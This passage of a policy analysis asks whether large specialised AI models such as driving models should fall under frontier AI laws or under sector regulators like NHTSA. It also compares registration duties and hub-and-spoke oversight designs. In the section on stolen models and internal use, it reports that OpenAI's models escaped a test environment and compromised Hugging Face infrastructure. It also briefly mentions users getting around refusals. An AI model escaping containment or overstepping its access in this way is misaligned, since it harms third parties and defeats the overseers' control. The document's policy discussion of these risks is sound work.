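That exchange is about cyberattacks and biological weapons, which nobody expects from a model that only steers cars. Anyone extending Thompson's worry to a driving model would have to show what else the model could do. One obvious candidate is steering a military vehicle, but Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis. The premise is fairly safe for a model whose abilities stay within its job, but much less safe for one built from a language model.

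### What the sector regulator knows

Coglianese's main argument against a dedicated AI agency, which the US congressman Ted Lieu had called for, is that the uses of machine learning are too varied for one agency to know enough to oversee them all. Platforms use it to choose posts, hospitals to detect cancer, and card companies to spot fraud. A single carmaker may use it to steer its cars, run its factories and manage its stock. Overseeing automated share trading takes expertise in financial markets, and overseeing medical devices or cars takes expertise of other kinds. An AI authority could learn a great deal about the carmaker's training run and still not know whether three hard-braking incidents per thousand miles is alarming.

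A vehicle regulator is better placed than a frontier AI authority to judge a driving model. NHTSA has ordered manufacturers to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and it can compare these with human drivers' crashes. The British white paper says regulators should weigh the benefits lost by not using AI as well as the risk of using it. For driving, that means asking whether an imperfect model would still kill fewer people than the drivers it replaces. A frontier authority that looked only for catastrophic abilities would have little reason to make that comparison.

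Familiarity with an industry can also help a regulator move quickly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports an interview with an expert on Chilean regulation, who described the national consumer agency's recommendation on AI transparency. Industry resisted it at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. The expert thought that sector authorities that know the limits of their powers could keep up with technology better than a legislature, though with some loss of democratic control. This is one person's account, and getting companies to label chatbots is much easier than judging a driving model.

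A regulator that knows about roads does not necessarily know about machine learning, and the white paper acknowledged that some regulators had limited access to AI expertise. Coglianese accepts that regulators would have to build up their data science, perhaps with help from a central body of experts. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that the expertise needed to spot system-wide risks may exist only among the staff of the major AI providers. If so, a new frontier authority would also struggle to recruit, and it would have to learn about roads as well to supervise driving models.

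Recommenders are a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that when a car crashes, investigators can usually trace the harm to a product failure fairly easily, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Harm from social media is extremely hard to attribute, and the research is still contested. Transport has also had more than a century to develop safety standards, and in the early decades of the car nobody thought safety was the manufacturer's responsibility. Ofcom has no equivalent of crash statistics for social media feeds, and no settled view of how much harm from a feed is acceptable. In 2023, Coglianese gave the effects of platforms' algorithms as an example of a problem that had been overlooked.

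So the premise is weaker for recommenders than for cars. But this does little to support a frontier law, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harms such as compulsive scrolling by teenagers. Better research and stronger online safety rules would address the problem more directly.

### Rules about outcomes

Outcome-based regulation, also called performance-based regulation, lets a regulator apply what it knows about a field without knowing much about the model. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) defines it as regulation that specifies the results companies must achieve and leaves the method to them. For the carmaker, a rule might require a car travelling at 50 km/h to stop before it hits a child-sized dummy that appears 30 metres ahead. Testers would need a track and a dummy, but not the model's parameters, and the same rule would apply whether the model was trained with 10^22 or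 10^26 FLOP.

The regulator could also set a maximum crash rate for the whole fleet, but it would have to wait for evidence that the fleet met it. Suppose the limit is one injury crash per million miles. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, a fleet exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance (e^−3) of driving 3 million miles without an injury crash. After 3 million miles with no injury crash, the regulator could be 95% confident that the fleet was within the limit. A thousand cars that each drove 100 miles a day would drive that far in a month.

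Deaths are much rarer. With a limit of one death per 100 million miles, the same fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death, which would take just over eight years. The carmaker would probably update its model many times in that time, and miles driven by an old version are weak evidence about a new one. The regulator would therefore have to rely on track tests and on less serious events, which show up sooner.

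Coglianese says rules of this kind require a regulator that can state the outcome clearly and monitor it. He thinks both are possible when machine learning is part of a larger system that outsiders can observe and test. A car is such a system, but someone must still decide how safe it has to be.

In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum (2025) later applied this reasoning to models with many functions. They find that outcome standards suit a tool with a single function but fit general models poorly. Nobody can write a stopping test for everything a chatbot might do. This is probably the best reason to treat a large driving model differently from an equally large language model, since the regulator cannot tell from compute which of them it can test.

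The effects of the other two kinds of specialised model differ in how easily a regulator could measure them. A regulator could limit how much force a robot arm may use on a person and check compliance with a sensor. For a recommender, it could use test accounts to count how often the feed shows children posts about self-harm. But most parents care more about the feed's effect on their children's wellbeing, which a regulator could not measure in the same way.

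Coglianese recommends management-based regulation where no outcome can be measured well enough. The company has to look for its own risks, write a plan to deal with them, train its staff and keep records, sometimes with outside audits. Governments already use this approach for food safety and the security of chemical plants. He cites evidence that it can reduce risk, but the long-term results are less clear and the work can turn into routine paperwork. SB 53's required safety frameworks are also management-based regulation, so a frontier law has the same weakness.

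### Existing powers and how they adapt

Software that keeps learning creates a problem for any regulator that approves a product once. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, deals with this through predetermined change control plans. A company applying to sell software that finds tumours on scans, for instance, can include a plan for future updates in its application. The plan sets out what the company intends to change, how it will retrain and test each new version, and how the changes could affect benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those updates without applying again. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new application.

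This is good evidence that a sector regulator can adapt its methods to machine learning, though it took time. The FDA raised the idea in a discussion paper in 2019, Congress gave it explicit authority in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. In Britain, the white paper credits the medicines regulator with similar initiative for publishing a roadmap in 2022 that clarified the requirements for AI in medical devices.

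A vehicle regulator could borrow the FDA's idea of agreeing in advance on a plan for updating a model. The carmaker might agree to run each new version through the same 10,000 simulated near misses and hold back any version that did worse than the last. The FDA can attach such a plan to an application, but American carmakers don't apply to NHTSA before sale. NHTSA would therefore probably need a new legal basis, such as a condition on an exemption or a recall settlement.

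Regulators' powers also have to change how companies behave. Narayanan and Kapoor think those powers have done so for self-driving cars, where several American regulators took a light-touch approach backed by the threat of revoking licences. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and became the market leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was known for its lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety helped cause these results is plausible, but they compare only four companies, and the fourth, Tesla, was still facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny when they wrote.

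The white paper's own case study of self-driving vehicles is the most damaging evidence against the premise. British road safety law worked by licensing human drivers, and the government conceded that such structures were "not fit for purpose" once software did the driving. Regulators could not fix this alone. In an earlier session of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry (2025), the barrister Louise Hooper pointed to a similar gap in product safety law, where it can be unclear whether an AI system counts as a product. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* describes a general pattern in which sector rules reach companies through existing relationships and are limited by them. A vehicle regulator already deals with carmakers, for example, but it may never have dealt with the AI lab whose model a carmaker has fine-tuned.

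Coglianese would fill each gap as it appears, by giving the problem to an existing regulator with relevant expertise or creating a new body for it. Parliament did something like this for driving when it passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. The approach depends on someone noticing the gap and on legislators finding time to address it, so a fast-developing product could be on sale for years before a law covered it.

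Specialised models should suffer less from this than general ones. Breeze's examples of products at the edge of Ofcom's powers were AI chatbots and image generators, and the white paper warned that large language models were unlikely to fall directly under any single regulator. A driving model clearly belongs to the vehicle regulator, and if that regulator lacks a power it needs, legislators know which body to give it to.

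### Whether a second regime adds safety

The British government rejected a new cross-sector AI regulator in 2023 because it would "introduce complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with the work of existing regulators. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, went further in comments to the White House science office. It asked Congress to override state laws on the design, development and training of AI models while leaving federal agencies with their existing authority. It also wanted agencies to replace rules written around human operators with performance-based standards. Such a statute would probably override much of SB 53.

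But the white paper objected to a regulator that would supervise uses of AI across the whole economy. A frontier law that mostly requires developers to publish and report information has less potential for conflict, because it doesn't tell the carmaker how its cars must brake. The white paper even suggested that the government could monitor language models by requiring reports on those above a certain size. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems. The cost of a law like SB 53 would be modest for a company as large as the carmaker.

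The claim that a second regime would add no safety therefore matters more than the claim about cost. It looks right for an ordinary driving model, since the carmaker would mostly be assessing whether the model could be used for weapons or cyberattacks. It would be wrong if the model had a dangerous ability that NHTSA had no reason to look for.

Relying on sector regulators also has drawbacks. Janis Wong of the Law Society told the parliamentary inquiry that sector rules draw on a sector's expertise but can lead to fragmentation. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes a serious problem of rules that overlap and contradict each other when several regulators apply their own to the same AI supplier. Businesses made a similar complaint to the British government before the white paper, and warned that small companies would bear the greatest burden.

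Most of this overlap affects suppliers of general-purpose models, who have customers in every sector. A driving model falls mainly under vehicle regulators. The robot controller is a harder case, because the same model might be used in a factory, a hospital and a home, and so come under separate rules for workplaces, medical devices and consumer products. But a frontier law would not replace any of those rules, so the robot maker would have to deal with four regimes instead of three.

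Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governance by many bodies requires those bodies to work well together, and they think decades of accumulating veto points and procedures have badly weakened the American government's ability to do this. They still argue against relying on one strong authority, though it might seem more realistic, because a system with a single point of control can fail all at once, for example if a technical breakthrough makes powerful models cheap to train. A law that identifies dangerous models by their training compute has the same vulnerability, whereas a stopping test would still work however little the model cost to train.

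Supporters of sector regulation could still accept a narrow check by another body. If there were even a small chance that the carmaker's model had picked up a dangerous ability, one round of testing before release might be worth the money. NHTSA would remain responsible for everything that happens on the road.

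## The case for bringing specialised models under a horizontal law

Advocates of frontier AI laws often argue that a horizontal law should fill the gaps sector regulators leave. Many people apply this argument to general-purpose models, because no sector regulator is responsible for a model that people can use for almost anything, but few extend it to large specialised models such as the carmaker's driving model. Some of the best-known advocates of frontier rules deliberately leave narrow systems out.

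### Who holds which view

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out the standard argument for frontier rules in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They explicitly exclude narrow models, even dangerous ones. They argue that someone who builds a model to make compounds more toxic intends or at least foresees the harm, so existing laws should already cover that person, and legislators should urgently amend those laws if they don't. However, a foundation model still counts as frontier AI if someone could fine-tune it to pose a severe risk in a single narrow field.

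Most later advocates also draw the line at general-purpose models. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) both define frontier AI as general-purpose, as do the safety commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes, however, that there is still no single agreed definition. A comment published by CNAS (2023), an American security think tank, called for a dedicated frontier regulator and for safety measures aimed at general-purpose foundation models.

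The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* criticises Britain's sector approach because many regulators lack resources, powers and technical expertise. Those gaps would matter just as much for a driving model, but the more centralised approach the paper suggests is for advanced general-purpose systems.

In its 2024 consultation response, the UK government made the case for binding duties only on developers of general-purpose systems, but said that developers of "highly capable narrow AI" might need new responsibilities later. It described these systems as foundation models that do a narrow set of tasks, normally within one field such as biology, and often at a superhuman level.

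The same year, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, proposed restricting the training of narrow systems on hazardous "dual-use" research, which could help people do serious harm as well as good. Because this rule depends on the training data, it would not apply to a driving model, however large.

The compute-only definitions in Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 would have covered some large specialised models, but none of these advocates argues that a driving model belongs under a frontier law because of its size. Anyone making that case has to rely largely on arguments about general-purpose models.

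### Why general-purpose models need a horizontal law

Anderljung and colleagues first argue that models can develop dangerous abilities their developers don't expect. As a language model grows, its overall error rate falls smoothly, but a particular skill can appear suddenly. Their examples include modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Other researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are, but the argument doesn't depend on them, because nobody can test a model on every task it might be able to do. Users also keep finding new abilities after release, for instance by asking the model to reason step by step or giving it a search engine. A health regulator that checked a chatbot's medical advice would have no reason to check whether it could also break into a bank's computers.

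The second problem is misuse after release. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find ways around the refusals. The developer also can't see whether a persuasive text is for a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same problem to argue for protecting the targets of misuse instead. The right approach probably depends on how well the target can defend itself. Email filters stop a lot of phishing, but there is no equivalent for a new biological virus.

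Models can also spread beyond their developers' control. In 2023, training one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars, but running it cost far less. When Meta announced its language model LLaMA that year, researchers had to apply for access to the parameters. Within a week, users had posted the parameters on several websites. Thieves can take a model even before its developer releases it.

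A regulator that supervises hospitals or banks can do little about misuse by criminals or hostile governments. They are harder to find and have no licences to lose. For this reason, Anderljung and colleagues think that sector rules, though valuable, would leave some of the most severe risks unaddressed.

In another version of the argument, Oli Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (2026) argues that only developers can prevent some harms, such as a model that starts sexual conversations with children, helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes human control. A shop that puts a chatbot on its website lacks the expertise and access to prevent these. Ritchie would rather ask the developer to fix the problem once than ask thousands of intermediaries to do so. He compares this with cars, where some rules cover how people drive and others require safety features such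 as seatbelts.

Ritchie would enforce the Seoul commitments through a new regulator for the largest models. AISI can't do this because it has no power to make a developer hand over a model or fix a fault. Some people fear that companies would share less with AISI if a regulator might use the information against them, so Ritchie would keep the two bodies separate and strictly limit what they could tell each other.

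The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety:

- no definition of acceptable harms and risks;
- no statutory power to obtain access to models;
- no independent verification of developers' safety claims;
- insufficient controls on training, containment and internal use before release;
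- no requirement for evidence of safety before release;
- no mandatory incident reporting;
- no power to restrict or halt deployment;
- insufficient safeguards for irreversible release, such as publishing a model's parameters;
- inadequate liability and redress;
- insufficient protection for whistleblowers.

This is a strong case for a law on general-purpose models, and the committee says frontier AI differs from conventional tools because it can serve many purposes. Several of the gaps are much smaller for a driving model, because vehicle regulators already have powers over approval, crash reporting or recalls. The remaining gaps mainly concern what happens inside the company and what happens if the model's parameters get out.

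The committee also suggests a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. The report's summary does not limit this duty to general models. A bill that copied the summary's wording could cover the carmaker, even if the committee did not have driving models in mind.

### Training runs that product regulators don't see

Product regulators see finished products, but many of the decisions that make a model dangerous are made during training. The UK government acknowledged in 2024 that existing rules often apply when a company deploys AI, and that regulators can struggle to enforce them against whoever trained the model. In its fictional example, an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that rejects a well-qualified candidate. The tool's maker had built it on a foreign company's foundation model, which was trained on biased employment data. The law commonly holds the last company in such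 a chain liable, in this case the accountancy firm, which could do least about the bias. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants those best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it.

This problem mostly disappears for the carmaker, because the same company trained the model and sells the car, so NHTSA can ask it about both. Ritchie's seatbelt comparison even supports the case for sector regulators here, since vehicle regulators set the rules on seatbelts. They already regulate the design of cars as well as their use.

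The robot controller is closer to the government's example. The robot maker bought a language model from an AI lab and may know little about how the lab trained it. But that language model is general-purpose, so a frontier law with a generality test already covers the lab.

Even so, a product regulator may find out about a training run very late. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute-based rules partly because governments often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even deployed it. If NHTSA knew a year in advance that a carmaker planned to train a model ten times larger than its last one, it could hire engineers and prepare tests. However, it could arrange this notice with the carmaker without a frontier law.

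A more serious problem is that the developer is the first to apply the generality test. A carmaker that considers its model too narrow to be covered files nothing in California and has no reason to notify the Commission in the EU. If the carmaker is wrong, the authority may never hear of the model. Even if the test covers the right models, the authority still needs a way to find them.

### Repurposing after approval

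A company could also change what a model does after a sector regulator has accepted it. Suppose the carmaker adapts its driving model to fly delivery drones. The aviation regulator would then have a claim to supervise the model, as NHTSA did when the model steered cars. If the carmaker later adapted it for tractors, warehouse lifts and household robots, the model might become general enough to meet a generality test. The carmaker would have to reassess whether the horizontal law applied, but the law would not need to cover the model from the start.

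This works less well if nobody planned the new uses. SB 53's test depends on what the developer designed the model for, so a driving model that later proved useful for many other tasks could still be outside the law. The EU definition, as quoted in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), depends on what a model can do, so it also covers models whose generality was unplanned. A legislature worried about repurposing could therefore remove the design condition and keep the rest of the test.

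No generality test would catch a model that moves from one narrow task to another that is dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules it could find. The system was still just as narrow, but it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be at least as deadly.

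But a compute threshold would have missed this system as well. The researchers published the experiment in 2022, when even Google's robot systems built on PaLM had used only about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The best-documented case of repurposing therefore supports rules about chemistry and biology, which Anderljung and colleagues also recommend, but gives little support to a law on large models in general.

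Their reason for excluding narrow models is that developers intend or foresee the harm, but that would not be true of a carmaker whose model had acquired a dangerous ability by accident. However, their evidence for unexpected abilities comes from language models. Whether a model trained only on driving can acquire such abilities depends on how well skills transfer between fields. If skills rarely transfer, the repurposing argument applies mainly to models that were already general.

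### Stolen models and internal use

A sector regulator usually gets involved when a product reaches the public. A model can cause harm before then, or without ever being released, if someone steals its parameters or the developer uses it harmfully inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a company's security and internal use of models as well as its products.

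The clearest example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), OpenAI disclosed the events to the EU's AI Office, while recent assessments suggest that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such incidents. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the British AI minister to ask what reporting requirements applied and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

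Internal use is also becoming more important. According to a letter from AISI, AI companies are now using AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this is speeding up development. The prime minister quoted the letter in a transcript published by Liam Byrne in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

These are good reasons for a law that covers what general-purpose developers do before release, but much weaker reasons to include a driving model. During tests it steers simulated cars, and it has no obvious way to attack another company unless engineers connect it to something that can. A platform normally uses its recommender internally, on its own servers, and Ofcom can already demand information about it.

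The risk of theft is a better argument for including specialised models. A generality test doesn't address this risk, because the number of tasks a model can do has little to do with whether thieves would want it. A vehicle regulator cares whether a stranger can hack a car on the road, but has much less reason to care whether someone copies the model from a data centre. At $1.80 per chip-hour, the carmaker's 90-day training run would cost about $78 million, and a thief could get the model for a fraction of that.

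The carmaker already has a strong incentive to prevent the theft of its driving model. The public has more at stake if the thief is an army that wants driverless vehicles. A government worried about that would do better with security rules for software of military value, because those would also cover such software when it is trained with less compute.

### Calling a model specialised

If specialised models are exempt, developers have an incentive to describe their models that way. Changing the description alone should not exempt a model, because the laws' coverage depends on its data, design and abilities. A developer that actually trains a model for one job is legitimately exempt. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) argues for specialised systems over general ones and objects that the EU AI Act puts more restrictions on some of them. On that view, an exemption that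 encourages developers to build narrower models is a benefit.

General models inside narrow products are the difficult cases. Suppose a carmaker uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model on text, images and road video. The model can write code and answer questions about chemistry, but the carmaker only connects it to a car's steering and brakes. Under California's SB 53, the carmaker could say that it designed the model for driving and not for generality of output. That would be a weaker defence in the EU, because the model can do many tasks whatever the carmaker intended. Relabelling general models as specialised is therefore a more serious problem under SB 53's wording than under the EU's.

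Few companies would gain much from it. A lab that sells a chatbot would not give up that business to avoid a transparency report, and the chatbot would still make it a frontier developer. The temptation is greatest for a company like the carmaker, which has no other frontier model and would be taking on the duties for the first time. The risk of a penalty might not deter it, because SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, while the training run in this example would cost nearly $290 million.

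Potentially dangerous specialised models are also difficult to detect. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes compute thresholds as a way to select potentially dangerous models for closer attention. A developer that decides its own model is specialised removes it from that selection before anyone else has looked at it. A cloud provider could report the size of the training run, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered compute providers.

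*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues, as Ball and Ramakrishnan do, for regulating companies instead of models. How each model is classified would then matter less, but legislators would still have to decide whether the law should cover a firm that makes only self-driving cars.

### The cost of one registration

A simpler remedy would be to make developers register every model above the compute threshold, whether or not they consider it general. Anderljung and colleagues propose registration and reporting for frontier models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists four duties: notifying the government before a frontier training run, describing physical security and cybersecurity, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests.

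Notification alone would provide most of the benefit for a specialised model. The carmaker would state how much compute it planned to use, what data it would train on, what the model would output and whether the model started from a language model. The company would also explain why it thought the model was too narrow for the law's other duties.

If the form took lawyers and engineers 200 hours at $500 an hour, it would cost $100,000, or about 0.07% of the $143 million computing cost of the carmaker's 165-day run. If falling prices cut the cost of such a run to $10 million, the form would add 1%, which would still not be a strong objection.

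The carmaker might worry more that a light duty would grow. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting frontier regulation with high-level principles and expect it to become more rule-based over time. This approach is sensible for chatbots, but a carmaker could reasonably fear that a short registration form would turn into an annual assessment of whether its driving model helps people make biological weapons. Legislators could reduce this risk by stating that registration leads to further duties only if the authority finds that the model is general.

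Petr Baudis, co-founder of the software company Rossum, told Computer Weekly (*The AI regulation gap*, 2026) that existing regulators could manage sector-specific concerns for now, but only with a clear distinction between ordinary risks and those that need central action. Registration would give an authority the information to make that distinction. If a carmaker registered a model trained only on road video, the authority could file the entry and do nothing more. If another carmaker's entry listed text and computer code among the training data, the authority could ask to test the model before accepting that it was specialised.

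A generality test can exclude an ordinary driving model from the heavier duties, but the authority can't check a developer's answer if it doesn't know the model exists. This is the weakest point in the argument that the test already catches repurposed models. Developers would also have to update their registration after release if they adapted the model for a new kind of task or gave its parameters to another company. Otherwise the authority would know what the carmaker had planned to build but could miss the later change.

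## Proposals that combine sector regulators with a central body

NHTSA could stay in charge of the carmaker's driving model and still get help from people who know how companies train such models. In a hub-and-spoke system, sector regulators (the spokes) make the decisions and a central technical body (the hub) advises them. Regulators could also borrow engineers from a shared pool, or coordinate among themselves without a central body, as four British regulators do. Or a legislature could pass a residual law, which applies only where no sector regulator has jurisdiction. Under a milder version, every developer of a large model would register and report incidents, and sector regulators would handle the rest.

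The table applies these designs to the driving model. Where a proposal leaves a point open, the entry is based on regulators' existing powers.

| Design | Who decides | Who pays | Who may demand the model | If the bodies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and spokes | Vehicle regulator | Taxpayers | Vehicle regulator; the hub needs consent | The vehicle regulator's view prevails |
| Shared pool | Vehicle regulator, using borrowed staff | Government | Vehicle regulator | The regulator can overrule a borrowed expert |
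| Coordination among equals | Each regulator, on its own subject | The member regulators | Each regulator, under its own law | Neither can overrule the other |
| Residual law | Whichever body has jurisdiction | Taxpayers or developers, as the law provides | Whichever body has jurisdiction | A court settles who has jurisdiction |
| Registration and incident reports only | Vehicle regulator, except on what developers must report | Taxpayers or developers, as the law provides | Vehicle regulator | Each keeps its own subject |

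### A hub that advises

In 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecoms and internet policy, asked for comments on AI accountability. In response, Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, proposed a hub-and-spoke model in which sector regulators would oversee the use of AI with guidance from a central agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has no regulatory powers. OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said AI would affect so many sectors that each needed regulators who understood its nuances.

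NTIA largely agreed in its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024). It noted that risks can cross sectors with foundation models, and also when someone deploys a specialised system in an unintended context. It expected agencies to need more capacity and possibly more legal authority. It suggested that a central body could give them technical and legal support. This would allow a "baseline plus" approach, with common standards for every model and extra duties for riskier ones. For the driving model, the baseline might be a document describing its training data and known failures, and NHTSA would add requirements about roads.

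During the carmaker's 90-day training run, an advisory hub would probably do nothing, because NHTSA would have no product to ask about. Before launch, NHTSA might ask the hub whether the carmaker's simulated near misses were a fair test. If the cars later started braking for no visible reason, the hub's engineers could help find the scenes that triggered the fault. NHTSA would still decide whether to press for a recall and could ignore the hub's advice.

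In their comment to NTIA, researchers at Boston University and the University of Chicago proposed a stronger central body, a "meta-agency" that would write baseline safety rules for AI and lend its expertise to other agencies. Its rules could conflict with a sector regulator's orders. For example, a baseline rule might require an outside test of every new version of a model when NHTSA wanted an urgent braking fix in every car that night. The statute would have to settle in advance which instruction took priority. The free-market R Street Institute objected more broadly to certification before sale, which it thought would treat new AI tools as "guilty until proven innocent" (R Street Institute's *Google comes out against a 'Department of A.I.'*).

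Google has since changed its position. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO) that industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. The FARO would write binding rules for developers of frontier models, subject to the agency's veto. Existing law would cover less capable AI. Outside auditors would check each developer once a year, at first by reviewing a predefined set of documents.

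Google would initially use 10^26 FLOP as the criterion for membership, then replace it with a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. The carmaker's 90-day run would fall below that threshold. The 165-day run would meet it, since Google mentions no generality test, but the carmaker would probably no longer qualify under the capability test.

Industry funding would let the FARO pay market salaries, a serious advantage because the people it needs could work for AI labs instead. But Google would be a member of the body it proposes, industry representatives would sit on the board, and the audit reports would be confidential. Several people who wrote to NTIA had already warned that companies can capture the auditors they hire. The FARO would also mainly set standards for frontier developers, so it would do less for NHTSA than the hub Google proposed in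 2023.

### What the American and British institutes do now

The most likely American hub is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In February, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, said he was working on a "hub and spoke" law with sector-specific rulemaking (Whitford, *US Representative Obernolte calls for 'hub and spoke' AI legislation*, 2026). He wants the centre to build a "regulatory toolbox" for sector regulators (MeriTalk, *Obernolte bipartisan sector by sector AI regulation is the way forward*). In June, the House Science Committee advanced his bill to give the centre a basis in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

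FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISSI to help government agencies judge how much a model could assist a novice with dangerous work. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly. The models mostly answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question.

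DualChem would be useless for testing a driving model, but chemistry was only the first subject the government chose, and Scale says it could build similar tests for any field that agencies care about. NHTSA would need something like a library of hazardous traffic scenes. It would have to keep them secret, as Scale does with its questions, so that carmakers couldn't train their models on them.

CAISSI also has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). An executive order of June 2026 directed the Treasury and two security agencies to design a voluntary framework and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities (McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). A model that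 only drives would presumably score close to zero on this benchmark. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly creates no power to require licences or approval before release. CAISSI therefore could not use the order to examine the carmaker's model if the carmaker refused.

The centre is also small and unsettled. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts its funding at $10 million a year. The carmaker's 90-day training run would cost nearly eight times as much. CAISSI has no permanent director, has stopped publishing its research, and now reports informally to the White House. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the tech industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money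 and attention. NHTSA might still be able to read an unpublished report on a driving model, but nobody outside government could check whether the agency had followed the advice.

Congress may give the centre more duties, mostly concerning frontier developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to report accidents to the centre and undergo audits by bodies the centre licenses. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the centre's director (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)), which would do little to ease worries about political control. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, also focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan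 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). A company that makes only driving models would probably gain or lose more from the toolbox than from either bill.

AISI has about eight times CAISSI's budget, according to figures from ABC News. AISI's best-known advice, such as the letter the prime minister quoted, goes to ministers. Neither institute appears to have tested a driving model for a vehicle regulator, so it is hard to say how well either would support such a regulator as a central hub.

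### A shared pool of experts

A regulator that needs a machine-learning engineer for five weeks a year can't sensibly hire one full-time, but ten such regulators could share one if they didn't all need help in the same month. The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022) proposed this kind of sharing after its researchers interviewed staff at British regulators of many sizes. The researchers found common shortages of skills, money and coordination, and recommended an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub to train regulators' staff, build shared tools, look for gaps in the rules and help regulators pool people and equipment.

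Government would pay to set up the proposed body, regulators would join voluntarily, and a politically independent centre of AI expertise would host it. The Alan Turing Institute fits that description of the host well, which is a reason for some caution about its finding that no other approach met all the interviewees' concerns.

Despite its name, this hub would act less independently than NIST would have under Google DeepMind's proposal. A vehicle regulator could bring in two of the hub's engineers while assessing the carmaker's model. They would work with whatever data the regulator could legally obtain and share with them, and the regulator would make the decision. If the carmaker had told the regulator about the project, the regulator might also ask the engineers, while the model was being trained, what evidence to request later.

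It is hard to decide who gets the pooled engineers when a medicines regulator and a vehicle regulator both have an emergency. The Alan Turing Institute wanted the pool to serve large and small regulators alike, but a small regulator with an urgent problem could still lose out to a large one that had contributed more staff. A reserve for emergencies would help, but it would leave some highly paid engineers idle.

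### Coordination without a centre

Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together Ofcom and the regulators for competition, financial services and personal data. The DRCF (2026) describes itself as a voluntary forum. It has no central decision-maker and is not a separate legal entity. The DRCF's *Call for Views* says that anyone who sends it information should treat that information as sent to all four members.

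The DRCF's work on personal AI agents, which can shop, pay or book things for someone, shows why its four regulators coordinate. The law firm Ashurst points out that if a payment agent used personal data to commit fraud on a streaming service, all four might have grounds to act. In October 2026, they published a joint statement on how existing law applies to these agents and how the regulators would work together (DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026)). On 16 November, they sent a letter to the Chancellor and three other ministers that reported on that work and set out what they expected of companies (DRCF (2026)).

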